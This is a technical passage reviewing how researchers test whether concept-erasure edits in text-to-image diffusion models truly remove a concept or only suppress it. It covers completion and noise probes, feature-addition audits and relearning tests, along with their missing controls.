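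In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) applied several tests of this kind, which they call probes, to the same set of edits. They explain that ordinary prompts are not enough because a diffusion model draws a coherent picture even from a string of random letters. If the prompt "a cat" produces a coherent picture without a cat, the word may have lost its meaning for the model, or the edit may be steering the model away from cats that it could still draw.

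### Avoidance and destruction

These two possibilities correspond to two mechanisms. In *guidance-based avoidance*, the edit changes where the prompt steers the picture. If the edit alters what the word "cat" adds to the noise prediction, the model can draw something else even though the rest of the network can still draw cats.

In *destruction-based removal*, the edit makes pictures of cats unlikely whatever the prompt, but doesn't change how the prompt guides generation. The word "cat" still guides the picture towards where cats used to be, so the result is something nearby, such as a fox.

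Suppose the original model draws a cat in one of every 1,000 pictures it generates from an empty prompt. Avoidance would leave that rate unchanged, and destruction might lower it to one in a million. A sample of 5,000 unprompted pictures would then contain about five cats after avoidance and almost certainly none after destruction. Counting this way is practical only for common subjects. A particular painter's style might appear so rarely without a prompt that nobody could generate enough pictures to notice its absence.

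Avoidance is a form of suppression. Destruction differs slightly from removal, because it makes a picture unlikely but still possible. In the abstract of the published paper, Lu and colleagues say only that destruction may remove the concept entirely. They also found edits that behaved like destruction under some probes and like avoidance under others.

### Three ways of helping the model

The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, ten objects (among them churches, golf balls and garbage trucks) and three styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol). Four of the seven edits were UCE, ESD-x, ESD-u and gradient ascent. RECE, another closed-form edit, repeatedly finds the embeddings that would still produce the concept and removes those too. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and then fine-tunes the model against them. The *task vector* method fine-tunes a copy of the model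 on pictures of the target, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − 1.75 · (fine-tuned weights − old weights)

In the *image completion* probe, Lu and colleagues covered the centre of a picture of the target and had the edited model fill the gap. In another probe, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model ran the rest.

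The third probe used only the ordinary prompt but added extra fresh noise after each denoising step:

next picture = (current picture − predicted noise to remove) + η · fresh noise

A larger η adds more noise during sampling, so the image can move further from the path it would otherwise take. If an edit merely diverts that path, the added noise may lead back to the concept. The test ran each prompt 24 times at different noise settings and used CLIP to select the image that best matched the target.

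The table shows how often a classifier gave the erased object as its top label. These percentages leave out the three styles. The last column shows how often the classifier recognised other concepts that the edit was supposed to leave alone.

| Edit | Ordinary prompt | Centre filled in | Finished after 5 steps | Finished after 10 steps | Extra noise, best of 24 | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
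| None | – | 77.7% | 78.0% | 78.0% | – | – |
| UCE | 4.4% | 69.1% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 69.1% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 68.5% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 68.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 66.8% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 63.8% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 61.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

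With an ordinary prompt, all seven edits look successful. Their results differ widely when the edited model finishes a picture that the original model began. After UCE, the object appears in 43% of the pictures when the original model runs the first five steps and 62% when it runs the first ten. After gradient ascent, it appears in 1% and 3%. STEREO does well with five steps and much worse with ten. Lu and colleagues also optimised inputs to bring the concept back. This generally worked better after UCE and ESD than after gradient ascent, task vectors or STEREO.

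The edits that best resisted attempts to recover the erased concept also did the most harm to other concepts. The classifier recognised those other concepts in 78% of the original model's pictures, compared with 75% after UCE, a small loss, and 52% after gradient ascent, a fall of about a third.

General damage cannot explain all of gradient ascent's resistance, because the edit also changed something specific to the erased object. The edited model still drew other objects recognisably from scratch about half the time, but it finished the erased object only 3% of the time, even when the original model had done the first ten steps.

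The gradient ascent edit had no retain set, so its harm to other concepts wasn't overfitting to one either. It trained on 500 generated pictures of the target, for 10 steps for English springer spaniels and garbage trucks and 60 in most other cases. Lu and colleagues kept the training short because longer gradient ascent does more damage, so a different number of steps could have changed both how well the edit resisted attempts to find the target and how much it harmed other concepts.

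### How much of the concept the probe supplies

Every edited model scores above 60% in the completion column, but these scores may partly reflect what was left uncovered in the original picture. The covered square measured 225 by 225 pixels in a picture of 512 by 512, or about 19% of the area. The classifier judged the whole picture, so it could recognise a church from the steeple and the roof, whatever the model had drawn in the middle.

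Running the classifier on the pictures with the gap left blank would give the missing baseline. If it recognised 60% of them, a score of 62% with the gap filled would mean that the model had added almost nothing.

Lu and colleagues also calculated a CLIP score for the filled square alone, which avoids this problem. The score was 29.5 for the original model, 26.9 for UCE, 24.8 for gradient ascent, 23.9 for ESD-u and 22.7 for STEREO. ESD-u scored lower than gradient ascent, although it recovered the concept far more often when finishing a picture or when given extra noise.

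CLIP scores need a baseline too. With an ordinary prompt, gradient ascent's pictures already scored 24.3, even though hardly any showed the object, so 24.8 is no real sign of recovery. UCE rose from 22.4 to 26.9. (The comparison is rough, because one score covers a whole picture and the other only a square.)

A model may produce a convincing filling from the visible part of the image alone. The task vector model completed recognisable versions of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, but a model can continue a swirl of blue paint across a gap without having kept the painter's style. Details that the visible part doesn't imply are better evidence that the concept remains. If the square covers a cat's whole face and the model draws whiskers, a nose and slit pupils, those details are less likely to come from the visible fur and paws.

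A half-finished picture supplies even more information, since the early denoising steps largely settle its layout and main shapes. If the original model ran all 50 steps, any edited model would "recover" the concept every time. A model that had never learned cats but could draw fur and eyes might turn a rough cat shape into something a classifier accepts as a cat. A model retrained without cats would show how often that happens. Without that comparison, UCE's 43% cannot be read as the share of knowledge that survived. The differences between edits are easier to interpret, because every edited model got the same kind of start.

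Extra noise gives the model no picture of the target, so recovery with this probe is more impressive. The problem is the number of attempts. If one run produces the target with probability p, and the runs are independent, then

chance of at least one success in 24 runs = 1 − (1 − p)^24

With p at 1%, that comes to 21%, so a model that draws a church once in a hundred attempts could appear to do so about a fifth of the time. A fairer control would run the usual sampler with 24 new seeds and use CLIP to choose among those pictures as well.

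Another result suggests that the extra noise may not be necessary. The "ordinary prompt" scores for these edits come from a sampler that adds no fresh noise. When Lu and colleagues used the same sampler with a standard amount of fresh noise, the target appeared in 20.6% of pictures after ESD-x, 18.3% after UCE and 13.8% after ESD-u. If each picture came from a single run, adding the standard amount of noise was enough to undo a good part of the edit.

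These numbers are hard to reconcile with the best-of-24 results. If each run independently had an 18% chance of success, 24 runs would almost always include at least one success, yet UCE's score was only 21.9%. Perhaps the successes came from the same few prompts, the stronger noise spoiled many pictures, or CLIP often chose a picture that the classifier didn't recognise.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, later ran the noise probe once per picture. It recovered the target in 4% of cases on average, with 9% for objects and none for styles, which shows that a single noisy run is a weak probe. They used a partly different set of edits and a strict detector, so the result doesn't show how much of the earlier recovery came from choosing the best run.

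For the published version of their paper, Lu and colleagues added a probe that uses a small classifier, trained to predict from a half-finished picture whether the final one will contain the target. At each step, the classifier's gradient pushes the picture towards a higher score. They report that this revealed traces of concepts in models that had resisted other probes. But the classifier has learned what the target looks like, so it could pass some of that information to a model that had lost it. Applying the same classifier to a model retrained without the target would show how much information the classifier adds.

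With enough help, a generator can produce pictures that it would never draw in normal use. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, 2025) accounts for this by defining a forgotten image as one that the edited model can no longer generate with a reasonable likelihood. The definition matters when someone searches for starting noise that leads to a particular picture. In Stable Diffusion, the starting noise for a 512-by-512 picture consists of 16,384 random numbers, whose squares nearly always add up to within about 3% of 16,384. If the search finds noise whose squares add up to 20,000, ordinary sampling would never produce the resulting picture.

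### What the model draws instead

The two mechanisms should also produce different replacement pictures. If the edit makes cats unlikely but still lets the prompt steer generation, "cat" should tend to produce the same closely related alternative each time. If the edit stops the prompt from steering generation, the pictures should be about as varied as those from an empty prompt.

Lu and colleagues tested this by applying each edit at increasing strengths and generating 25 pictures per concept each time. Gradient ascent and task vectors often produced one consistent alternative, while ESD-x and ESD-u gave more varied pictures. They also averaged the pictures' CLIP vectors and measured how far the average had moved from the original model's. The distance grew fairly steadily with edit strength for gradient ascent and task vectors, but for ESD each further increase in strength made less difference.

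The distance graph is weaker evidence than the pictures. Twenty-five copies of one fox and 25 different animals could have averages equally far from the original cats, so the distance doesn't measure variety, but a Vendi score for each set of pictures would. The shape of the curve also depends on what counts as doubling an edit's strength, which differs between methods.

The models that Cho and colleagues retrained without Van Gogh's paintings offer some independent support, since they had a consistent substitute for his style and the ESD model did not.

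But a consistent substitute doesn't prove that the concept was destroyed. UCE can map "cat" to "dog", and the model should then draw dogs every time, even if it could still draw cats. In these experiments, Lu and colleagues mapped the target to an empty prompt instead, and they acknowledge that avoidance can also produce consistent alternatives.

Gradient ascent and task vectors produced repetitive replacements without any retain set. If every "cat" prompt returns much the same brown dog, then, the edit has not necessarily narrowed the model to its retain set. Low variety on target prompts can accompany removal, so the developer has to look at retained prompts to find out whether the model is overfitted.

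### Adding weakened features back

The probes so far change the model's input or the way it samples. SAE-Audit, by Shi and colleagues (not the team behind ReTrack), changes the signals inside the edited model while it generates an image, without changing the weights or the prompt.

The method uses *sparse autoencoders*, networks that represent a model's internal signals as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, is a direction in the signal, and some features correspond to recognisable things such as fur. Shi and colleagues train the autoencoders only on the original model's signals, then apply them to the signals of both the original and the edited model. This lets them compare the two models feature by feature, using a dictionary that the edit did not affect.

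The audit starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in the target, such as one for a cat in a street and one for a dog in the same street. It keeps the cases where the original model draws a cat only when the prompt names one and the edited model draws no cat. It then examines three places in the network where the original model responds strongly to the target.

For each feature, μ_N is the average difference between its values for the "cat" and "dog" prompts in the original model, σ_N is the standard deviation of that difference, and μ_E is the average difference in the edited model. The audit calculates

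specificity A = |μ_N| / σ_N

persistence R = μ_E / μ_N, kept between 0 and 1

score = A · (1 − R)

Suppose μ_N is 2 and σ_N is 0.5, so A is 4. If the edit reduces the average difference to 0.2, R is 0.1 and the score is 3.6. If the difference is still 1.8 after the edit, the score is 0.4. Features therefore score high when they respond reliably to cats in the original model and barely respond to them in the edited one.

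The audit takes the ten highest-scoring features at each place and adds their original differences back to the edited model's signals, scaled by a fixed strength. The addition is the same for every prompt and seed. A control adds the same values to randomly chosen features to check whether any large disturbance would bring cats back. Shi and colleagues test on a type of scene they did not use to build the addition.

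The audit covered six edits and thirteen concepts. The table shows the share of test pictures in which a detector found the target after the addition, for four objects, four painters and three of the edits. For cats after UCE, the share was 0.76 with the selected features and 0.00 with random ones. With random features, the share never exceeded 0.08 in the table.

| Concept | Original model | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE |
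|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Bicycle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Truck | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Fire hydrant | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Seurat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Van Gogh | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Kirchner | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Monet | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Of the 78 combinations of edit and concept, 67 had enough usable cases to audit. Shi and colleagues counted a combination as recovered if the selected features beat the random ones by at least 20 percentage points and passed a statistical test. Forty combinations met both criteria, including 21 of the 23 for objects but only 5 of the 19 for styles, all for Seurat's style.

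### How far to trust the recovery rates

These are favourable numbers. Shi and colleagues audited every combination twice, using a different rule each time to choose the three places in the network, and counted a combination among the 40 successes if it passed under either rule. The separate counts were 22 and 37. Test results also influenced how the team constructed the addition, and some later runs reused test scenes that the team had already inspected. For these reasons, they describe all the results as exploratory.

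They then fixed the settings and tried to recover cats in new scenes after unlearning with UCE. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures with the selected features and in none of the 48 with random ones. If both kinds of feature were equally likely to produce a cat, all seven would come from the selected features about once in 128 tries, so the effect is probably real. But at about 15 percentage points, it is much smaller than one would expect from 0.76, and it falls short of the 20-point margin.

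A test on a newer generator, FLUX.1-schnell, was less convincing. After an edit to remove English springer spaniels, the detector found the dog in 11 of 48 pictures with the selected features and 8 of 48 with random ones. A difference of three pictures could easily be chance.

A high detection rate also doesn't mean that the pictures are good. The detector sometimes counted a picture of cat fur with no cat as a success. The bicycle pictures scored perfectly after all three edits in the table, although repeated frames filled them and displaced the person described in the prompt. For Seurat, a check on two of the five recovered combinations found that the result depended on whether the detector could choose "pointillism" instead, which suggests that dots of paint may have been enough for the detector to choose Seurat.

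Three raters also looked at one sample of pictures made after the UCE edit for cats. They judged that 10 of 20 pictures with the selected features showed a cat in the scene the prompt described, compared with 1 of 20 with random features.

A success rate also reduces each picture to a yes or a no. A score based on the detector's confidence can register partial recovery. Shi and colleagues define one as the share of the lost confidence that the addition restores:

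restored share = (score after addition − edited model's score) / (original model's score − edited model's score)

The restored share is limited to between 0 and 1. If the detector's score is 0.95 for the original picture, 0.05 after the edit and 0.50 after the addition, the restored share is (0.50 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 50%. With a cutoff of 0.6, the same picture would count as a failure. The confidence score records the partial restoration, but it doesn't show whether the missing half is the rest of the cat or just a sharper picture of it.

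A more basic objection is that the addition comes from the original model. Both the dictionary and the added values contain information about cats, and Shi and colleagues found that the addition could produce the target even when the prompt didn't mention it. The edited model may have kept the ability to draw a cat and lost only the signal that triggers it. Or it may be assembling a cat from instructions the audit supplied. Shi and colleagues leave open which explanation is right and how much information about the target remains in the edited model.

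A retrained model is less useful as a control here than it was for the other probes. It would probably arrange its internal signals differently, so the direction that means "cat" in the original model might mean nothing in the retrained one. If adding that direction failed to produce cats, it would be unclear whether the retrained model couldn't generate them or just represented them differently.

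The choice of features raises a further doubt about what recovery shows. In a separate test on cats after UCE, Shi and colleagues compared the features that the edit had weakened most with features selected as in SAeUron, a method that erases concepts by turning down the features most important to them. At the same strength and the same places in the network, SAeUron's features brought back cats in 21 of 48 pictures, and the weakened features did so in 8. The features that an edit suppresses most are therefore not necessarily the best at restoring the concept, so recovery shows that the model responds to a direction but doesn't identify what the edit changed.

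The weak results for styles have a similar explanation. When Shi and colleagues added the whole average difference between the two kinds of prompt, without reducing it to a few features, the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner came back. The zeros for Monet in the table therefore reflect the limits of a small set of features and are not evidence that the three edits removed his style.

### Reading recovery and its absence

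Recovery is stronger evidence that a concept was only suppressed when the probe supplies less information about it. Objects that reappear after ESD-x from the ordinary prompt, with only a standard amount of sampling noise, are strong evidence because nothing in the procedure describes the target. Recovery from a half-finished image is weaker evidence, and recovery from signals copied from the original model is weaker still unless a control shows what those signals do on their own.

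Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods steer the model away from a concept instead of removing it. The evidence for this is good for UCE and ESD-x, because several quite different probes recovered the concept and Shi and colleagues found that both edits responded to their additions. The evidence is mixed for task vectors and STEREO.

A failed probe shows only that this kind and amount of help did not recover the concept. STEREO would have passed if the test had stopped at five steps from the original model, and Monet's style seemed to be gone until someone tried a different direction. The edits that come closest to removal have also undergone fewer probes, because SAE-Audit did not include gradient ascent, task vectors or STEREO. A concept that no probe recovers may still return quickly when someone fine-tunes the model.

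None of these results measures overfitting, because every probe tests only for the target concept. In two of the invented models, the edit only suppressed cats. One of them draws dogs on boats, while the other mostly draws the dog on the lawn from its retain set. Both might still complete 60% of half-finished cats, so the probe would put them in the same group.

Overfitting can make a probe misleading. If the model turns almost any input into that dog on its lawn, it will turn a half-finished cat into the dog too, and the developer may think it has lost the ability to draw cats. The developer can guard against this by running the same probe on something that should have survived the edit. For example, the original model could start a picture of a dog on a boat, which was not in the retain set, and the edited model could take over after ten steps. If the edited model cannot finish that picture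 either, its failure with cats is very weak evidence that it has lost the concept.

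## Testing how quickly the concept can be relearned

In a *relearning test*, the developer briefly fine-tunes the edited model on a few pictures of the target concept, then counts how often the concept appears in its output. If the edited model still has most of what it needs to draw cats, it should relearn them faster than a model that had never seen a cat could learn them. Lee and colleagues' bilingual language model recovered Korean this way.

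Without the retrained model for comparison, recovery might only be new learning. In the invented example, after training on fifty pictures, the retrained model drew 120 cats in 1,000 attempts, while the model that had only suppressed cats drew 914.

The developer should train both models on the same pictures with the same settings, and count cats at several points during training. With enough training, both models will draw a cat almost every time, and the difference between them will disappear.

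### Recovery without a control

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) ran relearning tests on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 edited with UCE and ESD. The target concepts were ten objects, such as churches and French horns, and five painters' styles.

One of their two procedures was DreamBooth, which people normally use to teach a generator a particular thing, such as their own dog, from a handful of photographs. It pairs the photographs with a rare word, v, and minimises

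(error on the target pictures, with the prompt "a photo of a v") + λ · (error on pictures of a general class)

The second term helps keep the model from overfitting to the new pictures. Liu and Zhang set λ to 1 and trained for 500 steps. They call their evaluation "instance-level", and the training pictures show particular instances of the concept, such as individual churches.

The other procedure reverses ESD. For about 200 steps, it pulls the edited model's noise prediction for the target prompt c towards

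ε(x_t, c*) + γ · [ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, ∅)]

Here c* is a broader prompt, such as "a photo of a building" when c is "a photo of a church", and γ sets the strength. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the target object.

| Edit | Original model | After the edit | After DreamBooth | After reversed ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 58.3% | 48.8% |

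(The paper's text gives 59.03% for the last figure, but the results for the ten objects average 48.8%.)

Some of the individual results provide little evidence about relearning. UCE had not removed golf balls, which the classifier still recognised in 68.5% of pictures before any relearning. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar failure, at 80%. After DreamBooth, the rate for golf balls fell from 68.5% to 15%, so the attempt to restore the concept made the model worse at drawing it. Liu and Zhang also timed the recovery of cassette players, which took about four minutes with DreamBooth and six with reversed ESD. But there was little to recover, because the classifier had recognised cassette players in only 6.75% of the original model's pictures.

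Liu and Zhang conclude that both edits suppress concepts without eliminating them. However, they compared only the original, edited and retuned models, with no control that had never been trained on the concepts. DreamBooth is designed to teach models new concepts, so it might have taught French horns to a model never trained on them. Their formal criterion has the same weakness. It counts a concept as not removed if a small change to the weights gives the model any chance of producing it, which could be true even of a model retrained without cats.

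The formula for reversed ESD leaves unclear whether the original or the edited model supplies the predictions. If ESD has worked as designed, the word "church" steers the edited model away from churches, and strengthening that signal should steer it further away. The strong recovery therefore suggests that the predictions came from the original model, although Liu and Zhang elsewhere describe the procedure as using signals within the edited models. If the original model did supply them, the edited model was learning from it how to draw churches again.

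Their conclusion may still be right, since Lu and colleagues recovered objects after UCE and ESD without any training. But the relearning results add little to that evidence. They don't rank the edits consistently, because DreamBooth recovered more after UCE while reversed ESD recovered more after ESD.

### Recovery compared with a retrained model

Mandal and Gottwald (2025) included the missing control in *UNO*. Their editing method, also called UNO, continues training on retained data and adds a penalty when the gradients for the retained data and the forget set point in similar or opposite directions. They tested it on two VAEs small enough to retrain. One had to forget the handwritten digit 1, and the other had to forget faces labelled male in a collection of celebrity photographs.

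For the relearning test, they trained each edited model on 20 target pictures for 50 updates. They did the same with a model that had trained only on retained data, then calculated

recovery ratio = |p_50 − p_0| / |r_50 − r_0|

The numbers p_0 and p_50 are the shares of the edited model's pictures that a classifier assigns to the target before and after relearning, and r_0 and r_50 are the same shares for the retrained model. If the edited model goes from 1% to 31% while the retrained model goes from 1% to 21%, the gains are 30 and 20 percentage points, and their ratio is 1.5. A ratio well above 1 suggests residual knowledge of the target in the edited model.

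| Edit | Digit 1 | Male faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | – |
| Gradient ascent alternating with retained training | 0.315 | – |
| Moon and colleagues' method | 0.261 | 1.443 |
| UNO | 0.270 | 1.357 |
| UNO-S | 0.288 | 1.529 |
| Gradient surgery | 0.288 | 1.329 |

Gradient surgery trains on retained data after subtracting the part of the gradient that lies along the forget set's gradient. UNO-S alternates gradient surgery with UNO. Mandal and Gottwald tested four edits on faces, and after each one the model relearned the target faster than the retrained model learned it. On digits, every edited model was slower than the retrained model, so the same method can pass the test on one dataset and fail it on another.

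Reporting these ratios to three decimal places overstates their precision. Each comes from a single run, with 128 generated pictures per measurement. Suppose the target's share rose from zero to 30% in the retrained model and 40% in the edited one, for a ratio of 1.33. The ten-point difference would have a standard error of about six points, before allowing for differences between training runs. The agreement among the four face edits is also weaker support than it looks, because all four ratios use the same retrained model as their baseline. If that model learned unusually slowly in its only run, every ratio would be too high.

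Mandal and Gottwald also edited a much larger generator to replace golden retrievers with labradors, but retraining it would have taken too much computation. They mention that ESD was particularly resistant to relearning in their experiments, whereas Liu and Zhang found it easy to reverse. The two tests used different models and training procedures, and neither included a retrained model for comparison, so it is hard to say how fast relearning should have been.

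### Slow relearning and damaged models

Slow relearning can mean that the edit made the model hard to train. On digits, gradient ascent had a recovery ratio of zero, the best possible score, but its FID was 612, compared with 20.7 for the original model. A generator in that state may be unable to learn any digit in 50 updates. Alternating gradient ascent with retained training also severely damaged the model, with an FID of 267.

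The other four digit edits had FIDs between 21.8 and 25.1, so visible damage does not explain why the edited models relearned the digit slowly. The edits may have removed the digit, or they may have moved the weights to a point from which 50 updates make little progress. FID is computed from the images a model generates now, so it may not reflect how well the model can learn.

A developer could check this by teaching both models something that neither has seen. In the invented generator, which draws animals and vehicles, teapots would do. Suppose brief training on fifty pictures produces these results, out of 1,000 attempts:

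| Model | Cats after training on cats | Teapots after training on teapots |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without cats | 120 | 140 |
| Edited, hard to train | 30 | 35 |
| Edited, resists only cats | 30 | 138 |

Both edited models relearn cats slowly, but one learns teapots just as slowly, so its slowness with cats is not evidence that the concept was removed. The same comparison could also help when a generator is too big to retrain. If an edited model learns cats from fifty pictures much faster than it learns several unfamiliar objects of similar complexity, it probably retained something about cats. This is a weaker control than retraining, because nobody can be sure that two objects are equally hard to learn.

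The speed of relearning also depends on which weights the fine-tuning can change. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, golf balls returned after fine-tuning an ESD-u model on only 50 images, while ESD-x was about four times as resistant. The paper attributes this difference to ESD-u changing the same weights that standard fine-tuning updates, which lets training reverse the edit directly. But ESD-x, which changes only cross-attention, did not look more thorough than ESD-u in Lu and colleagues' tests with half-finished pictures. A relearning test should therefore include a run that can change every weight.

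### Relearning convergence delay

A single count after 50 updates leaves out how the model got there. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, add up the error over the whole relearning run:

delay = Σ [error on the forget set after t steps − lowest achievable error], summed from t = 0 to K

A higher delay means the model had a larger error for longer. If the remaining error is 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 at four successive steps, the delay is the sum, 7.5. If the error also starts at 4 but falls more slowly, to 3, 2.25 and 1.69, the delay is about 10.9. A model that starts at 8 and halves its error at each step, as in the first example, has a delay of 15. The delay therefore depends on both how large the model's error is at the start and how quickly it learns.

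For a simplified case, in which the loss is convex (shaped like a bowl) and training uses plain gradient descent, Tran and Woo prove that

delay ≤ (λ_max / λ_min) · (starting error − lowest achievable error)

The fraction is the *condition number*, the ratio of the loss's steepest curvature to its flattest. Gradient descent must take steps small enough for the steepest direction, so a high condition number slows progress in the flattest one. Neither factor directly measures what the model knows.

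Tran and Woo designed an edit to increase both. At each step it calculates

new weights = α · old weights + (1 − α) · random weights − η · g_r + c · η · g_f

where g_r and g_f are the gradients of the error on the retain set and the forget set. The last term makes the model worse at the target, and the random weights move the network back towards its untrained state, where the condition number is usually higher.

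In their image-classification tests, SalUn had a high delay but poor accuracy. After forgetting a random 30% of one dataset, it correctly classified 57% of the retained training pictures, compared with 93% for a retrained model. The version of Tran and Woo's edit that only added noise also had a high delay but reached 88%, a much better compromise than SalUn's. Neither delay shows how much knowledge remained.

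The results for Stable Diffusion were the opposite. Tran and Woo added gradient ascent and noise to existing edits meant to remove explicit content. The delay fell from 538 to 517 with ESD and from 530 to 507 with SalUn, so the models relearned slightly faster. Tran and Woo claim resistance to relearning in generative tasks in their abstract, but in their discussion they acknowledge the faster relearning and attribute it to Adam, the training algorithm used for this test. Another possibility is that the models were easier to train because they were less damaged, since FID improved in both cases.

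An edit designed to delay relearning as much as possible could remove knowledge, but it could also cause delay without removing any. Replacing all the weights with random ones and training on retained data would amount to retraining from scratch, and adding some random noise to the weights may achieve part of that. In many simple networks, however, multiplying the weights into a unit by 100 and dividing the weights out of it by 100 leaves every output unchanged but makes the loss much steeper in some directions. Gradient descent then needs smaller steps, so the rest of the network learns more slowly.

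Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, which can reduce this problem. Someone who wants the concept back can use Adam, so resistance to plain gradient descent offers limited protection. There would be better evidence of removal if the model relearned the concept slowly with several training algorithms and if probes that the edit wasn't designed to resist also failed to recover it. The relearning time should also match that of a model retrained without the concept, since a longer time may only show that the edited model has become hard to train.

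### When the training examples teach the answers

A relearning test can fine-tune the model on data that doesn't include the erased concept. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) cites a study in which an erased concept reappeared after fine-tuning on unrelated data. Results from language models show why this kind of test still needs a control, even though the concept's return looks like strong evidence of suppression because the training examples contained no pictures of it.

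*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. (A different team wrote the survey of generative unlearning.) The researchers wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each of 200 invented authors. They used Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, so its training data could not have contained anything about them.

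Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the held-out questions improved significantly, although facts about one invented author should not reveal facts about another. They attribute this to spurious correlations in the benchmark. For instance, the correct options might tend to be longer or more specific than the wrong ones. A careful version of this test would put all ten questions about an author in either the training set or the held-out set, so that the training questions couldn't reveal facts about the authors in the held-out ones.

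If Phi-1.5 had been an edited model, its improvement would have looked like recovered knowledge. Suppose fine-tuning on retained questions raises an edited model's accuracy on forgotten ones from 30% to 47%. If the same training raises the accuracy of a model that was never trained on data about the authors from 30% to 45%, only two of the 17 points remain to be explained. An image generator trained on foxes and tigers might likewise get better at generating cats even if it had retained no knowledge of them.

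Recovery after fine-tuning on retained data can still suggest that a model never lost the knowledge. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model edited to forget certain biology knowledge answered 29.9% of the relevant questions correctly. After fine-tuning on five retained examples, it answered 62.4% correctly, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five examples are unlikely to have taught it that much, so most of the knowledge was probably still there.

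The format of the examples also affects the result. Feng and colleagues took one model that had unlearned biology from multiple-choice questions and another that had unlearned it from full documents, and fine-tuned each on both formats. Relearning usually took fewer examples when the format matched the one used in the edit. A test that uses a different format from the edit could therefore make the edit look more thorough than it is.

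Even the method of scoring multiple-choice answers can change whether a model appears to have relearned the concept. One method picks the letter from A to D to which the model assigns the highest probability. Another compares the average log-probability of the words in each option. After fine-tuning, the edited models regained roughly the original model's accuracy by the first method but not by the second, especially those edited with NPO. Perhaps they had relearned how to pick a letter but not how to produce the answer itself.

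Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluations add as little information as possible and disclose an "injection budget". In their example, an optimised prompt of 100 tokens, from a vocabulary of about 32,000, can carry around 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the answers one such prompt elicited. Fifty photographs contain far more information. For image generators, it would be more practical to report the number of pictures and training steps, and to repeat the test with one, five and twenty pictures.

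### Copies that look like recovery

Fine-tuning on a few target pictures can itself cause overfitting. If the model memorises fifty photographs of cats and returns one of them for every "cat" prompt, recovery as measured by a detector will be nearly complete, even though the model may still be unable to generate any other cat.

Suppose all fifty pictures show tabbies, and the developer trains the invented models for ten times as long as before. The results out of 1,000 might be:

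| Model | "cat" | Near-copies of the fifty pictures | "a white long-haired cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without cats | 890 | 846 | 14 |
| Concept removed | 902 | 861 | 11 |
| Concept suppressed | 957 | 62 | 824 |

All three models draw cats for "cat", but only the suppressed model draws many that differ from the training pictures. The difference shows up in the number of near-copies and in the response to a prompt for a kind of cat that was absent from the fifty pictures. The retrained model is still needed because a generator that can draw white long-haired dogs might combine that coat with what it has learned about tabbies to draw a white long-haired cat.

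The copying test described earlier works here too, with the relearning pictures as the reference set and other photographs of tabbies as the baseline. A Vendi score for "cat" would show whether the model generates only the same few animals. Long training can make even a suppressed model start copying and stop generating other cats, which would hide the knowledge it had kept. The developer should therefore run these checks early in training as well as at the end.

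Liu and Zhang's style results show why such checks matter. They used CLIP to compare pictures with a description of each painter's style. For Caravaggio, the score was 0.226 for the original model, 0.099 after ESD and 0.971 after DreamBooth. They interpret scores above the original model's as especially strong restoration. But CLIP scores for pictures that match their prompts are usually around 0.3, so the 0.971 probably comes from a different calculation or a mistake. If it is correct, DreamBooth did more than restore what ESD had suppressed, and the model may have been reproducing its training pictures. For objects, Liu and Zhang describe DreamBooth's results as visually diverse, which is some evidence against wholesale copying, but they report neither a variety score nor a search for copies.

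Overfitting from the original edit can also interfere with this test. A model that cannot draw a dog on a boat will probably fail at "a cat on a boat" even if it has fully relearned cats. The new prompts should therefore vary the cat's breed, colour or pose, and use only settings in which the edited model can still draw other animals.
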